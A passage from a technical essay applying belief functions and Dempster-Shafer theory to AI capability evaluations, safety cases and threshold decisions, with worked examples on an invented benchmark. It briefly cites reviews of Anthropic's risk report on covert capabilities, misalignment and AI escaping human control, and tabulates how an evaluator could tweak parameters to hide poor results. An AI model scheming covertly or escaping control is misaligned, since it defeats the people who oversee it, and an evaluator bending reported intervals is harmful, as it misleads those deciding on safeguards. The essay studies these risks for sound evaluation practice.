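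In *A new approach to updating beliefs* (2013, dating from 1990), Fagin and Halpern update probability bounds by applying the ordinary rule to every compatible probability distribution and reporting the lowest and highest results. Their example is a puzzle about three prisoners, a, b and c, one of whom, chosen at random, will be pardoned. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. The chance that a will live depends on how the jailer chooses between b and c when both are going to die, so it could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Fagin and Halpern's method gives exactly this range, while Dempster's rule gives 1/2, which is correct only if the jailer names b whenever possible.

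The two methods also give different results when an answer is ruled out in the log-reading example, where the masses were 0.5 on {middle}, 0.1 on {high}, 0.2 on {middle, high} and 0.2 on the whole frame. Suppose a partial review finds nine fails, which rules out a high score. Dempster's rule raises the belief in "middle" to (0.5 + 0.2)/0.9 = 0.78. The method for bounds gives 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71, because it allows that the 0.2 on {middle, high} may have belonged entirely to "high". The masses here are probabilities of the script's possible states, and the review rules out only the state in which the script swaps passes and fails, so 0.78 is the appropriate figure.

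Applying Dempster's rule to bounds can produce impossible results. Suppose two teams grade the same 200 attempts, and both record 118 passes, 62 fails and the same 20 unresolved items. Each team's masses are 0.59, 0.31 and 0.10, which bound the score between 59% and 69%. Combining the two sets of masses with Dempster's rule gives a range of 73.5% to 75.1%, above the highest score the model could have. The rule assumes independent reports about one fact, but these masses are shares of the same attempts. The teams should compare their records attempt by attempt, which in this case would leave the range unchanged.

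Cuzzolin reports that a major objection to likelihood-based belief functions is that combining the belief functions from two samples can give a different answer from pooling the samples first. Combining calibrated contours can also destroy their guarantee against false beliefs. Suppose two independent samples each give a false claim a belief of at least 1 − α with probability α, for every α between 0 and 1. Each then gives the claim a belief of 0.95 or more 5% of the time. If the evaluator reduces each result to a mass on the claim and a remainder on the whole frame, Dempster's rule gives the claim a belief of 0.95 or more about 20% of the time.

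The table sorts the constructions by what their masses mean.

| Construction | Meaning of the masses | How to add another result |
|---|---|---|
| Log-reading script | Evidence from a source that may be faulty | Dempster's rule, if the other source is independent |
| Shares of passes, fails and unresolved items | Bounds on the chance that a random task is a pass | Merge the records task by task |
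| Nested neighbourhoods | Evidence about how far off the count may be | Dempster's rule, if the two sets of masses come from separate audits or graders |
| Rings and capability bands | Probabilities of whole cells | Update the probabilities |
| Dempster's random interval | Evidence based on independent hidden numbers | Dempster's rule or pooled counts, which agree for separate samples |
| Relative likelihood and calibrated contours | Fit to one sample, or error rates over repeated samples | Pool the tasks and recalculate |
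| Likely gains from better elicitation | Evidence from earlier models | Dempster's rule, if the new evidence comes from different models |

### Numerical confidence in safety cases

Safety engineers have tried to combine evidence numerically for decades. In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Six of the methods used Dempster-Shafer theory or a close relative. Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the 12. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce, and one had an example that didn't suit the test.

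One of their counterexamples applies a Dempster-Shafer method to a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence for every hazard, the support for "all hazards are dealt with" is 0.801. When they replaced the evidence on one hazard with evidence that was 0.9 against the claim, the support fell only to 0.765, so the argument was still acceptable under the method. When they next relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it, the support fell to 0.079.

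In a collection of AI evaluations, too, twenty reassuring tests could hide one alarming result, and splitting a benchmark into more parts could change the total. Graydon and Holloway object that nobody has shown that typical analysts get trustworthy answers from these methods, though they don't conclude that the underlying mathematics is wrong. The best support they found for the methods was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, and neither compared the calculated confidence with what later happened to real systems.

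Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) answer in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that the order of work was wrong. In their approach, reviewers first look for reasons to doubt each claim and check that the argument is logically sound. The claim about the 21st hazard would fail at that stage, so nobody would calculate a total. They call the relabelling problem contrived, because splitting a test campaign into ten parts should reduce confidence in each part. The first answer is convincing, but the second relies on the analyst to make that reduction, since the arithmetic doesn't require it.

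In their answer, they defend numerical confidence but not Dempster-Shafer theory. They consider the theory plausible for judging how evidence bears on a claim but a poor fit for the logical steps of an argument, and they use ordinary probability instead. They also acknowledge that practitioners in surveys and interviews have shown little enthusiasm for numerical methods.

Work on AI safety cases has run into similar difficulties. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied two earlier methods from Bloomfield and Rushby to part of an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each. One method assumes the components are independent and multiplies the confidences, giving 0.993⁷, or about 0.95. The other adds the doubts, giving 7 × 0.7%, or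 about 5%, which is an upper bound on the total doubt however the components depend on each other. The two methods give nearly the same result at such high confidence, but few judgements about a model's future behaviour could justify 99.3%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, because overall confidence keeps falling as an argument gets longer. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several diverse arguments for the same claim might do better.

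In practice, developers may give no figure. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that Google DeepMind had provided no analysis of how much confidence its claims needed. The reviewers recommend asking developers for this analysis, or at least for the parts of the case they consider weakest. They didn't assess confidence themselves because the case still had unresolved objections. Bloomfield and Rushby also propose resolving objections before assessing confidence. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence to create an illusion of rigour, and calls for a written reason whenever someone dismisses an objection.

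Researchers are still developing numerical methods. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, which is related to Dempster-Shafer theory, to revise confidence while a system is running. It points out that purely verbal review is limited because an objection either refutes a claim or leaves it untouched. Numbers can represent partial doubts, but the evidence so far supports using them to find weak points, not to approve a system.

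### A procedure for evaluators

1. Check that the tests address the same claim, with the same model version, tools and budget. If they don't, report them separately.
2. Investigate any single result that would refute the claim if it were sound. Don't let a combined figure outweigh it.
3. List everything the tests share, including tasks, answer keys, graders, software, possible leaks and the audits behind the masses. Different benchmark names don't make two tests independent.
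4. Publish each test's masses and belief intervals before any combined result, so that readers can try another method.
5. Use Dempster's rule only if the masses represent evidence and the sources are independent. If the sources overlap, model the shared fault, as in the leak example, or leave the results separate.
6. Report the conflict before rescaling, and show how the answer changes with reasonable discounts.

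For the two software tests, the entry could read: "Test one gives 'capable' an interval of [0.60, 1] and test two gives it [0, 0.50]. The conflict is 0.30. If the tests are independent, the combined interval is [0.43, 0.71]."

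## Acting on a belief interval at a capability threshold

AI developers' safety policies often set capability thresholds. A threshold describes an ability, such as doubling the pace of AI research, and the policy sets out what the developer will do once a model has it. The developer must decide whether to install safeguards, even if the evidence gives only a belief interval.

Suppose the invented benchmark measures a dangerous ability, and the policy counts a model as dangerous if its number of passes after re-grading reaches a set threshold. Safeguards prevent all the harm and carry a loss of 1 whether or not the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without them carries a loss of 5, and releasing a harmless one without them carries no loss. The evidence is the set of nested neighbourhoods around 124 passes, with masses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

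### Lower and upper expected loss

With ordinary probabilities, the expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. A belief function leaves open where in a focal set the truth lies, so the developer calculates the average twice:

lower expected loss = the sum of m(B) × (the smallest loss in B),

upper expected loss = the sum of m(B) × (the largest loss in B).

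With a threshold of 128 passes and no safeguards, the losses are as follows.

| Focal set | Mass | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 to 126 passes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 to 130 passes | 0.3 | 0 | 5 |
| 112 to 136 passes | 0.2 | 0 | 5 |

The lower expected loss is 0 and the upper is 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.5. If the threshold is 120, every count in the innermost set is dangerous, so the bounds rise to 2.5 and 5.

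When only two losses are possible, here 0 and 5, the bounds on expected loss are 5 times the belief and 5 times the plausibility that the model is dangerous. If the loss grows with the score, the developer needs the focal sets to calculate the bounds, because the belief interval isn't enough. For example, if the loss is only 2 for 128 to 131 passes and 5 for higher counts, the upper expected loss is 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.6.

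### Three decision rules

The pessimistic rule chooses the action with the smallest upper expected loss. The Hurwicz mixture weights the upper expected loss by α, called the pessimism index, and the lower expected loss by 1 − α, then chooses the action with the smallest weighted sum. Setting α to 1 gives the pessimistic rule.

The pignistic rule, which Philippe Smets proposed in 1990, turns the belief function into a single probability distribution by spreading each mass evenly over the members of its focal set. The developer then calculates an ordinary expected loss. Of the 13 counts from 118 to 130, three reach 128, and of the 25 counts from 112 to 136, nine do. The pignistic probability of "at least 128" is therefore

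0.3 × 3/13 + 0.2 × 9/25 = 0.141.

| | Threshold of 120 | Threshold of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief interval for "dangerous" | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| Expected loss without safeguards | 2.5 to 5 | 0 to 2.5 |
| Hurwicz mixture, α = 0.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Pignistic expected loss | 4.45 | 0.71 |
| Loss with safeguards | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 120, every rule leads to installing the safeguards because even the lower expected loss is more than 1. With a threshold of 128, the pessimistic rule leads to installing them and the pignistic rule doesn't. The Hurwicz mixture does if α is above 0.4.

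Whether the two rules lead to different decisions depends on the loss from a missed capability. At the higher threshold, the pessimistic rule calls for safeguards whenever that loss exceeds 2, while the pignistic rule calls for them only when it exceeds about 7.1.

Mathematics alone doesn't determine which rule to use. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2018) applies five classical rules for decisions under complete ignorance to an investment example. After he removes one share that is never better than another, each of the remaining four ranks first under at least one rule. He also describes Arrow and Hurwicz's result that a few reasonable requirements make the choice depend only on each action's best and worst outcomes. This result supports the Hurwicz mixture but doesn't determine α. How much pessimism to apply is a policy decision, and the developer should make it before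 seeing the results.

### How the pignistic probability depends on the description

A single probability is convenient, and *The intersection probability* (Cuzzolin, 2022) notes that rules such as the pessimistic one use only particular bounds, not the whole representation. But the pignistic probability depends on how finely the frame divides the answers. If the frame contains only "below 128" and "at least 128", the masses of 0.3 and 0.2 both go to the set containing both answers, and splitting their total evenly gives "at least 128" a probability of 0.25. The expected loss is 1.25, so the pignistic rule now calls for installing the safeguards.

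The pignistic rule applies the principle of indifference within each focal set, so Denœux's objection to that principle applies here too.

Other methods also produce a single probability. Cuzzolin's own proposal, the intersection probability, starts with each answer's lower probability and adds the same fraction of each interval's width, using the fraction that makes the probabilities sum to 1. All the rows below use the same masses.

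| Method | Probability of "at least 128" | Expected loss without safeguards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pignistic, nested sets of counts | 0.14 | 0.71 | No safeguards |
| Pignistic, two answers only | 0.25 | 1.25 | Safeguards |
| Pignistic, rings instead of nested sets | 0.21 | 1.06 | Safeguards |
| Intersection probability, nested sets of counts | 0.24 | 1.18 | Safeguards |

The belief interval for "at least 128" is [0, 0.5] in every row, so the pessimistic rule gives the same decision each time. An evaluator who uses a single probability should at least check whether another reasonable description of the answers would reverse the decision.

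### Which bound a claim needs

A customer who needs a model that passes at least 120 tasks should look at the belief that this model does, which is 0.5. The claim's plausibility of 1 means only that no evidence contradicts it, which would also be true for an untested model.

A developer who claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs a low plausibility that the model has it. With a threshold of 128, the plausibility of "at least 128" is 0.5, so the belief in the safety claim, "below 128", is only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

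If a report gives only the belief in danger, readers can't tell a model that passed thorough testing from one that was never tested. The statement "The belief that this model is dangerous is 0" is correct here and sounds reassuring, but it would be equally correct if nobody had run any tests. Readers need the plausibility to distinguish the two cases. Low scores from weak elicitation have the same effect as no testing, because they leave the plausibility of a higher attainable score at 1.

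### How developers and evaluators word inconclusive results

Safety documents usually express these judgements in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that one kind of unknown, severe misalignment is "very unlikely". (Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.) The report also lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. "Unlikely" could describe a low best estimate or a low plausibility, which can differ widely, as 0.14 and 0.5 do in the example. The limitation suggests that the plausibility is higher than the headline claim implies, but it doesn't show how much higher.

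A threshold's wording matters most when the evidence falls close to it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must be "plausibly attributable" to AI automating that research. In belief-function terms, the speed condition seems to call for a best estimate, while the causal condition requires only plausibility.

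*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote about AI's effect on speed. In the public report, Anthropic described the effect as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A reader of the public sentence would reasonably conclude that Anthropic had ruled out a factor of 2.

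METR later estimated the pace of progress from an index that combines many benchmarks. Brinsa reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. If the estimates are treated as a set with no weights, the claim "at least twice as fast" has a belief interval of [0, 1]. METR also had other evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted, and most of the team concluded that progress was probably about twice as fast.

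People drew different conclusions from evidence this close to the threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had crossed their early warning threshold. These two judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

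Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also separated their best guess from what the evidence could rule out in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an October review of the same report for METR. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

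If a low-risk judgement relies on the models' limited abilities, as Anthropic's does in part, the plausibility that they are capable enough to cause a catastrophe must be low. That plausibility can rise with every new model, and it is hard to establish by testing that it is low. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that the risk report covers, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on what the model could do. The tasks weren't hard enough to provide one. METR still judged that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this was a reasonable best guess based on past trends, mistakes it saw in the tests and some information from Anthropic.

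### Do pessimistic rules reward ignorance?

The pessimistic rule creates a better incentive than a rule that waits for belief in danger. If a developer runs no tests, that belief stays at 0 and the waiting rule never requires safeguards, whereas the pessimistic rule requires them until there is evidence that the model doesn't need them. One objection to the pessimistic rule is that it rewards ignorance, because anyone who wants safeguards can get them by leaving the bounds wide.

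Another objection to pessimism is that one version of the rule can stall decisions. In *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty*, a pessimistic voter switches candidates only if the lower expected gain from switching is at least zero. With a threshold of 128, adding safeguards has an expected gain between −1 and 1.5, and removing them has one between −1.5 and 1. Neither change passes the test, so the developer would keep its current arrangement. A policy that uses this version should therefore make safeguards the default. The version that compares the upper expected loss of each action doesn't stall, because it always selects the action with the smaller loss or finds a tie.

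### When more testing is worth its cost

The developer can also gather more evidence before deciding. Suppose re-grading all 200 attempts would settle whether the count reaches 128, and the developer doesn't release the model in the meantime. The developer would then install safeguards, at a loss of 1, only if the model is dangerous. The upper expected loss is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 plus the loss from re-grading and delay, compared with 1 for installing safeguards immediately. Under the pessimistic rule, re-grading is therefore worthwhile if the loss from re-grading and delay is less than 0.5.

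The pignistic rule gives nearly the same answer. Re-grading reduces its expected loss from 0.71 to 0.14 plus the cost of re-grading, so re-grading is worthwhile at a cost of up to about 0.56. Two developers who disagree about whether to install safeguards now could still agree to spend 0.4 on re-grading first.

With a threshold of 120, a developer following the pessimistic rule wouldn't pay anything for re-grading. The plausibility of danger is 1, so in the worst case the developer would pay for both the re-grading and the safeguards. The same is true under total ignorance, where the interval is [0, 1]. This is a weakness of the rule, because it gives someone who knows nothing about a model no reason to find out more. Giving some weight to the better case fixes this. Under total ignorance, a developer using a Hurwicz mixture with α = 0.8 would pay up to 0.2 for a conclusive test. Alternatively,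 the policy can require certain tests.

Real tests are rarely conclusive, and a test is worth running only if some possible result would change the decision. In the example, the pessimistic rule leaves out the safeguards only if the plausibility of danger falls below 0.2. More tasks of the kind that Mythos 5 already solves wouldn't lower it. METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to bound the model's capabilities by testing alone.

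Information from the developer may take less work to obtain. For its preliminary assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few of its own tests during 10 business days of access. The drawback is that the assessment then depends partly on the company that developed the model.

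Some bounds will stay wide however much a developer spends on evaluation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to bound this risk confidently even over a period of months. A developer that waited for narrow bounds would postpone its decision indefinitely, so it has to compare the burden of the safeguards with the harm of being wrong.

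When the possible harm is very large, the choice of rule may matter less than the masses. Suppose the threshold is 150 passes, above all three neighbourhoods, and missing the capability means a loss of 1,000. To allow for a serious grading fault, the evaluator moves a mass of 0.05 from the outermost neighbourhood to the whole range from 0 to 200. The upper expected loss is then 50 and the pignistic expected loss about 12.7. Installing safeguards means a loss of 1, so both rules favour it, but neither would without the 0.05. The evaluator should therefore look next for evidence of such a fault, because the decision depends entirely on a mass that started as a guess.

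## Writing the report so that readers are not misled

The person who decides about safeguards has often not run the evaluation, so the decision depends on how they read someone else's report. After the hand review in the invented example, the nested neighbourhoods around 124 passes gave the claim "the score is at least 60%" the belief interval [0.5, 1] and the claim "at least 64%" the interval [0, 0.5]. Readers can easily misunderstand these numbers:

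- They may take [0.5, 1] for a range of scores, from 50% to 100%. The observed score is 62%, and the interval is about the probability of a claim.
- They may take the midpoint, 0.75, as the best estimate of that probability. Nothing in the evidence favours it, and the pignistic probability is 0.89.
- They may read the belief of 0 in "at least 64%" as disproof. Disproof would be a plausibility of 0, and here the plausibility is 0.5.
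- They may read a plausibility of 1 as near-certainty, although an untested model would get the same plausibility.
- They may take worst-case bounds for a confidence interval. The range of 59% to 69% before the review has no confidence level and doesn't allow for sampling noise.

### Two meanings of "at least 50%"

Readers can still misread bounds that are stated in words. Guallart (2024), in *Modal Semantics for Reasoning with Probability and Uncertainty*, discusses the sentence "Ann believes that the probability of raining tomorrow is at least 50%". It could mean that Ann has a definite probability in mind, such as 60%. It could also mean that she has no definite probability in mind and thinks only that it can't be lower than 50%. Guallart considers the second meaning the usual one in everyday language, but a common formal logic of probability can express only the first. Writing the second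 in that logic as "at least 50% but not more than 50%" doesn't work, because that means the probability is exactly 50%.

Writing "the probability that the score is at least 60% is at least 0.5" creates the same ambiguity, because a reader may think the evaluator calculated a higher figure and is being cautious. In Guallart's alternative logic, a belief counts as an ordinary probability only if the belief in the claim and the belief in its denial add up to 1. An evaluator can let readers check this by reporting three numbers instead of the interval.

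| Claim | Weight for | Weight against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is at least 60% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The score is at least 64% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The weight for a claim is its belief, the weight against it is the belief in its denial, and the undecided weight is the width of the interval. These three numbers contain the same information as the interval, but they don't look like a range of scores and have no midpoint. They also make it clear that a claim with a belief of 0 can have a large undecided weight. This format is probably better for readers who don't know the theory, though that is a judgement and not an experimental result.

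### What experiments on readers have found

The experiments described here used confidence intervals and ordinary numerical ranges. None showed readers belief and plausibility values, so applying their results to belief intervals is an extrapolation.

*Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers. The questionnaire gave a 95% confidence interval for a mean, from 0.1 to 0.4, and six statements to mark as true or false. All six were false. The researchers accepted 3.45 of them on average, and the first-year students, who had not yet taken a class on statistical inference, accepted 3.51. Among the researchers, 59% agreed that there was a 95% probability that the true mean lay between 0.1 and 0.4. A 95% confidence level actually means that over many repetitions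 of the experiment, 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

The questionnaire probably exaggerates the confusion. It had no "don't know" option, so someone guessing at random would accept three statements on average. A knowledgeable person could also defend one of the statements, that a hypothesis is "likely to be incorrect", because it is vague. Still, only 3% of the researchers rejected all six statements, and those who rated themselves as more experienced did no better. An evaluator can explain what an interval means in one sentence, and shouldn't rely on expert readers to remember it.

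Readers also make their own assumptions about which values in a range are most likely, and *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found in three studies that these assumptions differ widely. Some people thought values near the middle were more likely, and others didn't. The results were similar whether the range was for an outcome or a probability, which makes these the most relevant experiments for belief intervals. More numerate people were more likely to imagine a bell curve. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found instead that highly numerate people were more prone to imagine a roughly even spread, so an evaluator can't predict how readers will interpret a range from their skill with numbers.

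Dieckmann and colleagues found that adding a best estimate made people more likely to imagine a bell curve, and that simple graphics reduced the differences between readers. A best estimate therefore suits the confidence interval around 62%, where values near the middle fit the data better. Adding one to the worst-case range from before the review would mislead readers, because the evaluator had no evidence about where in that range the score lay. The evaluator should state this lack of evidence explicitly in the report.

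Readers' motivations can also affect the distribution they see in an ambiguous range, as Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found in two studies reported in *Seeing What You Want to See*. A developer could therefore read the interval [0.5, 1] as 0.95, while a critic reads it as 0.55. Stating the undecided share and explaining where it comes from makes both readings harder to justify.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

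Evaluators may worry that a wide range makes them look incompetent. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in several experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, some also saw a numerical range, and some saw a sentence saying the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the change from the estimate alone, in standard deviations.

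| Measure | Numerical range | Sentence without numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.45 | +1.17 |
| Trust in the number | −0.17, not significant | −0.75 |
| Trust in the source | +0.02, not significant | −0.28 |

The vague sentence reduced trust far more than the range did. The second experiment replicated the loss of trust in the number but not the loss of trust in the source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people in 12 countries. A range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but did not change how trustworthy its source seemed, while a statement of uncertainty without numbers could make both seem less trustworthy.

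The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in earlier studies of environmental health risks, 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. These participants were also members of the public, and a safety team or a regulator may react differently. But the evidence is strong enough to advise against a line such as "some results may be affected by grading issues". "Twenty of the 200 results are unresolved, so the score is between 59% and 69%" is more informative and probably reduces trust less.

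In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the unemployment range, or changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", and found no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers without context may not notice that an interval is wide. A report should therefore say what the width means for the decision, for example that the range includes scores on both sides of the threshold.

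Their first experiment also shows how easily bounds and confidence intervals get mixed up. They reported a range of "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", but it was a 95% confidence interval, so the true number could lie outside it.

### How a reporter can bend the result

Pinto Prieto (2024), in *Combining Uncertain Evidence*, warns that people will see the output of mathematical methods for combining evidence as objective information. But much of a belief function's output depends on the evaluator's choices. In the next table, the evaluator keeps the masses at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and changes only the distances, after seeing the count.

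| Aim | Observed passes | Claim | Distances 2, 6, 12 | New distances | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a customer's threshold | 124 | At least 60% | [0.5, 1] | 1, 2, 4 | [1, 1] |
| Hide a poor result | 110 | At least 60% | [0, 0.2] | 10, 11, 12 | [0, 1] |
| Stay below a danger threshold | 124 | At least 64% | [0, 0.5] | 1, 2, 3 | [0, 0] |

Narrow neighbourhoods make a doubtful success look certain, and wide ones make a likely failure look undecided. Wide neighbourhoods are harder to criticise because they seem cautious. A reader who looks only at the last column can't detect either problem.

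The evaluator can also adjust the claim. With the original distances, "at least 56%" has a belief of 1, so an evaluator who can choose the threshold afterwards can report certainty. Setting the masses by hand does not guarantee against this.

Evaluators can best protect readers by writing down the claim, the distances, the masses and the treatment of crashes before the model runs, and by giving a dated copy to someone outside the team. If they have a good reason to change the plan, such as discovering a broken grader, they should publish the results under both plans and explain the change.

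It also helps to state what the result depends on in terms a reader can judge. For "at least 60%", a sceptical reader only has to consider how likely re-grading is to change the number of passes by at most 4.

### Why a simple payment rule can't reward honest intervals

For single probabilities, there is a standard way to reward honesty. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the report and what then happens. As *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains, a rule is proper if an honest report is always the forecaster's best choice. The quadratic rule, for example, charges (1 − q)² if a claim with reported probability q is true and q² if it is false. A forecaster who thinks the probability is 0.7 expects to pay

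0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q²,

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The same paper notes that the quadratic rule stops being proper for people who dislike risk, and that a proper rule may still pay too little to make costly research worthwhile. An evaluator might honestly report a rough guess because nobody paid for the hand review.

Intervals are harder. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2012 that no real-valued scoring rule does for sets of probabilities what proper rules do for single ones. Any such rule must either weaken the reward for honesty or let more precise reports beat some imprecise ones. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a version in which an honest report must do at least as well as any other under every probability that the forecaster considers possible. The reason it fails can be put in three steps:

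1. A forecaster who knows nothing considers every probability from 0 to 1 possible. For [0, 1] to be their best report under all of these, it must score at least as well as any other report, both when the claim is true and when it is false.
2. A forecaster whose honest interval is [0.5, 0.7] could then report [0, 1] and never lose by it.
3. Honesty is still their best choice only if [0.5, 0.7] scores exactly as well as [0, 1] in both cases. The same is true of every interval that leaves both outcomes possible, so all of them must earn the same.

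A rule that gives the same reward for every report gives nobody a reason to be honest or to do any work. Checking a forecaster's record has a similar weakness. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a test that adds up the lower ends of many intervals, adds up the upper ends, and checks whether the number of true claims lies between the two sums. This test can detect intervals that are too narrow, but never ones that are too wide. Ten claims with the interval [0.5, 0.8] pass if between five and eight are true, while ten claims with the interval [0, 1] always pass.

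### Ways around the impossibility result

One response is to penalize vagueness. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, proposes penalties that average two kinds of error, roughly making false judgements and failing to make true ones. A report of [0, 1] avoids the first kind but not the second. This is sensible, although someone has to decide how bad vagueness is compared with false judgements, and the forecaster will adapt their reports to that decision.

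*Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) argues that an interval can be judged only relative to a model of the data and a decision. It scores a forecast by the loss that a pessimistic reader suffers after acting on it. If the data come from a set of different probabilities, like tosses of coins with different biases, no fixed forecast has a better worst-case score than that set. For any one decision, though, there are sets whose score a single probability can match. But against any rival forecast, the set the data come from does strictly better for at least one decision.

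That result supports publishing intervals when a report has many readers with different decisions to make, as most public evaluations do. Fröhlich and Williamson also find that the forecast with the best score can underestimate the losses that follow from acting on it. An evaluator who reports intervals may have to choose between a good score and trustworthy uncertainty, a choice that doesn't arise with single probabilities.

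In Singh and colleagues' scheme, the reader tells the forecaster how they will turn the interval into a decision and pays the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. If the reader always uses the midpoint, a forecaster who believes [0.5, 1] earns the same from reporting [0.5, 1], [0.6, 0.9] or 0.75, so the rule neither rewards nor punishes honesty.

Their solution is to randomise. The reader announces in advance a plan to draw a random weight after receiving the report and use it to pick a point between the two ends of the reported interval. If the quadratic rule then scores that point, both ends affect the payment. The forecaster does best at every possible weight only by reporting both ends honestly.

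This avoids the impossibility result only if two conditions hold. The forecaster must value their own uncertain payment using the reader's weights, which someone who is truly undecided might refuse to do. Small changes in probability must also lead to different actions. A choice between installing safeguards and not installing them is too coarse, because many different intervals lead to the same choice.

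Any scheme of this kind also requires that the true score eventually become known. It could work for claims about the benchmark score, which a later hand review settles, but not directly for the attainable score, which nobody observes. For now, committing to the masses in advance is the more practical safeguard, and evaluators who regularly publish intervals before a review could start recording how those intervals compare with the reviewed scores.

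### A sample report

This version covers the invented benchmark after the hand review. The 20 earlier audits are invented too.

> The model attempted 200 tasks once each, with the tools and limits listed in the appendix, and passed 124, a score of 62%. The automatic grader had left 20 attempts unresolved, which allowed any score from 59% to 69%, and a reviewer then graded them by hand and found 6 passes. If every grade is right, the model's success rate on new tasks of this kind is between 54.9% and 68.8%. This is a 95% confidence interval, so the method captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated evaluations, assuming the tasks are independent and a random sample of their kind. When experts re-graded 20 similar benchmarks of the same size, the count of passes was off by at most 2 in ten of them, at most 6 in another six, and at most 12 in the last four. An error of up to 12 here would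 put the score between 56% and 68% and widen the interval for the success rate to 48.8% to 74.4%. Before the run, the evaluator chose one claim to assess: "After expert re-grading, the score on these 200 tasks would be at least 60%." The audits give a weight of 0.5 for this claim and 0 against it, and leave 0.5 undecided. Its belief is therefore 0.5 and its plausibility is 1. These are bounds on the claim's probability, not scores, and their midpoint is not an estimate. The evaluator also fixed the distances of 2, 6 and 12 passes before the run, along with their weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are the shares of the audits in each group. The method is adapted from *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty*, which deals with election polls, and its use on benchmarks is new. The support for the claim comes entirely from audits that found an error of 4 passes or fewer, so it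 depends on these choices. It would be 0.27 or 0.73 if the smallest distance had that weight, 0.8 if the middle distance were 4, and 0 if the smallest distance were 5. Moving a weight of 0.05 from the largest distance to "any score is possible" would not change it, and the weight against the claim is 0 in all these cases. The evaluation does not show how well the model could do with better tools or more compute.

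The report gives the counts first, so someone who reads only one paragraph still knows the score and what happened to the doubtful items. The weights of 0.27 and 0.73 are the 95% confidence limits for a share of 10 out of 20, so they are a less arbitrary test than two figures picked by the evaluator. The fifth row is unflattering and is the one an evaluator would be most tempted to leave out.

### The same result, reported misleadingly

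The left-hand column, read from top to bottom, is a short report on the same evaluation.

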